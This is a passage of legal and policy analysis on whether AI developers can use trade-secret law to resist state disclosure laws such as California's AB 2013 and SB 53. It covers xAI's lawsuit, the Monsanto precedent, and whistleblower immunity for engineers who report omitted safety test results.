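The first AI case to test these arguments concerns California's AB 2013. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources of the data, their size, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law has no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and the next day published a brief summary that it said revealed no secrets. xAI argued that fuller compliance would destroy the value of its knowledge of how to choose and prepare data.

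On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. He accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found xAI's description of its own datasets too general to show what the state would be taking, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI had acknowledged that many developers' datasets overlap and argued that the differences are competitively important. It had not claimed that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

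OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without suing. *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Walker, suggests that xAI therefore needs to explain why its situation is different. The firm also stresses that the judge left the trade-secret claim open, to be decided on a fuller record.

xAI appealed. Its lawyers argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect, and California replied that the company still hadn't identified a specific secret that it would have to publish. At the hearing on November 18, 2026, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training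 data?*, reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. The appeals court had published no decision by November 28. The trial judge has paused his own proceedings, and the law stays in force in the meantime.

The case doesn't involve a test result, so it can't show whether one is a trade secret. A developer also couldn't easily bring the same claim against SB 53, which lets developers redact their trade secrets. But a state that removed or narrowed that permission could expect a similar lawsuit. Judging by the March order, the developer might first have to say what its secret was and how it differed from what rivals already knew, presumably in sealed court filings.

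Risk findings would meet part of that demand more easily than training data do, because a pair of success rates from before and after refusal training is already specific. The developer would have more trouble showing that rivals could profit from those rates, and general statements about fierce competition wouldn't be enough. Hattingh also expects laws about catastrophic risk to be safer from such challenges than AB 2013, because the public has a more immediate interest in avoiding mass deaths than in knowing where training data came from.

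AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, years before the duty existed, and a company cannot go back and decide not to release a model. Jones Walker thinks this may strengthen xAI's property claim, because developers had no notice when they invested. Hattingh agrees that California's argument from choice is considerably weaker for those older models. A law on risk findings could avoid this problem by applying only to tests run after its start date, which would give developers notice and resemble the third period in *Monsanto*.

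Companies can make a separate free-speech claim that the state may not force them to speak. In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit classed the required price information as commercial speech, which governments may regulate more freely. Judge Bernal thought AB 2013's summaries were probably commercial speech too, but he still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would prevail. Judge Bea would have struck down Oregon's demand that companies explain their pricing decisions, but he accepted most of its demands for figures. On Judge Bea's view, a state could more easily require line (a) of the invented summary, a test score, than line (c), a judgement about risk with reasons.

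### Telling an official

A person inside the company can sometimes lawfully disclose a trade secret even when nobody can make the company publish it. Since 2016, section 1833(b) of the federal criminal code has protected individuals from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The same protection covers secrets in court papers filed under seal. Companies must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. If they don't, they can't recover extra damages or legal fees from anyone they didn't tell.

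Suppose a developer praises its safeguards in a transparency report but leaves out one that failed. An engineer who believes this breaks SB 53's ban on misleading statements could give the test results to the state Attorney General. She would have the immunity even if the results were the developer's most valuable secret and her suspicion was wrong. An outside tester with a non-disclosure agreement could do the same, since the section is not limited to employees. But it protects "an individual", so an organisation such as METR couldn't be sure of protection if it disclosed the results in its own name.

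The engineer has no immunity if she gives the results to a newspaper. The immunity also requires a suspected violation of law. If the developer's report made no claim about its safeguards, she might know of a serious danger that isn't illegal. SB 53 protects some safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger, but it doesn't expressly bar a trade-secret claim, so she might have to argue that her employer's lawsuit was retaliation.

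Courts have also made employees prove that they qualify for whistleblower immunity. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company employee took files and gave them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's claim because the court didn't yet know what the documents contained or whether he would use them only to investigate a violation. A careful engineer would take only the two pages that show the omission.

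EU law gives more protection to people who speak publicly. Article 5 of the trade-secrets directive requires courts to reject a claim against someone who revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest, and it also protects freedom of expression. The conduct need not be illegal, and the person need not go to an official in confidence. An engineer in Paris who told a journalist about the omission would therefore have a defence that her colleague in San Francisco lacks. She would still have to convince a court that hiding the result was wrongdoing, since a safeguard that doesn't work is not misconduct in itself.

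### Whether today's rules bind later legislators

Hattingh argues that the rules legislators adopt now will be hard to tighten, because companies plan around them and a company that has relied on settled rules has a stronger claim when the state changes them. He therefore thinks states have limited time to set appropriate expectations. The redaction clauses in California, New York and Illinois are an obvious concern.

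The history behind *Monsanto* counts against the strongest version of this claim. Congress explicitly promised pesticide companies confidentiality in 1972 and withdrew the promise in 1978. The promise protected data that companies filed while it was in force, but the EPA could publish data filed afterwards without owing compensation. If California amended SB 53 in 2028, a developer might have a claim over results from 2026, but probably not over results from 2029.

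The current promises are also less firm than the 1972 promise, which barred the EPA from publishing marked data. For example, California officials who forward an incident report within government need only consider the risk to trade secrets. Developers cannot easily claim that they expected the law to stay the same, since Governor Newsom has already sought advice on strengthening it and California requires disclosures about products as varied as cookware and pesticides.

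Scores quickly lose their value to rivals, so compensation for publishing a 2026 score in 2028 would be small. A state could avoid paying it by not requiring disclosure of old results, but the public would then learn less about models still in use.

Hattingh's concern is more convincing for methods. A developer might spend years building a private set of tests, or a training technique that it uses on every new model, while the law allows it to redact them. A later law requiring publication would apply to a secret the company still relied on, and the company could cite the redaction clause as the state's assurance. In *Monsanto*, the Court looked at when the company filed its data, but xAI argues from when it developed its methods. No court has decided which date matters for an AI disclosure law that involves no application or licence. The choice of date matters less for a test score, which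 a company would file soon after producing it, than for a technique it may have developed long before filing.

A developer might also write a frank quarterly summary for California officials because the state has exempted these summaries from public records requests. If a later legislature required the state to publish that summary online, the developer would have good reason to object. A change that covered only future summaries would be fair to the developer.

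Acting early helped Oregon. Its exception was decades old when the drug companies sued, and that was enough to persuade a judge who otherwise sided with them. Adding a public-interest exception to the frontier AI laws now, as Hattingh proposes, would put companies on notice before they invest further. Legislators who aren't ready to decide when publication is justified could take the simpler step of stating in the redaction clause that it creates no expectation about future reports.
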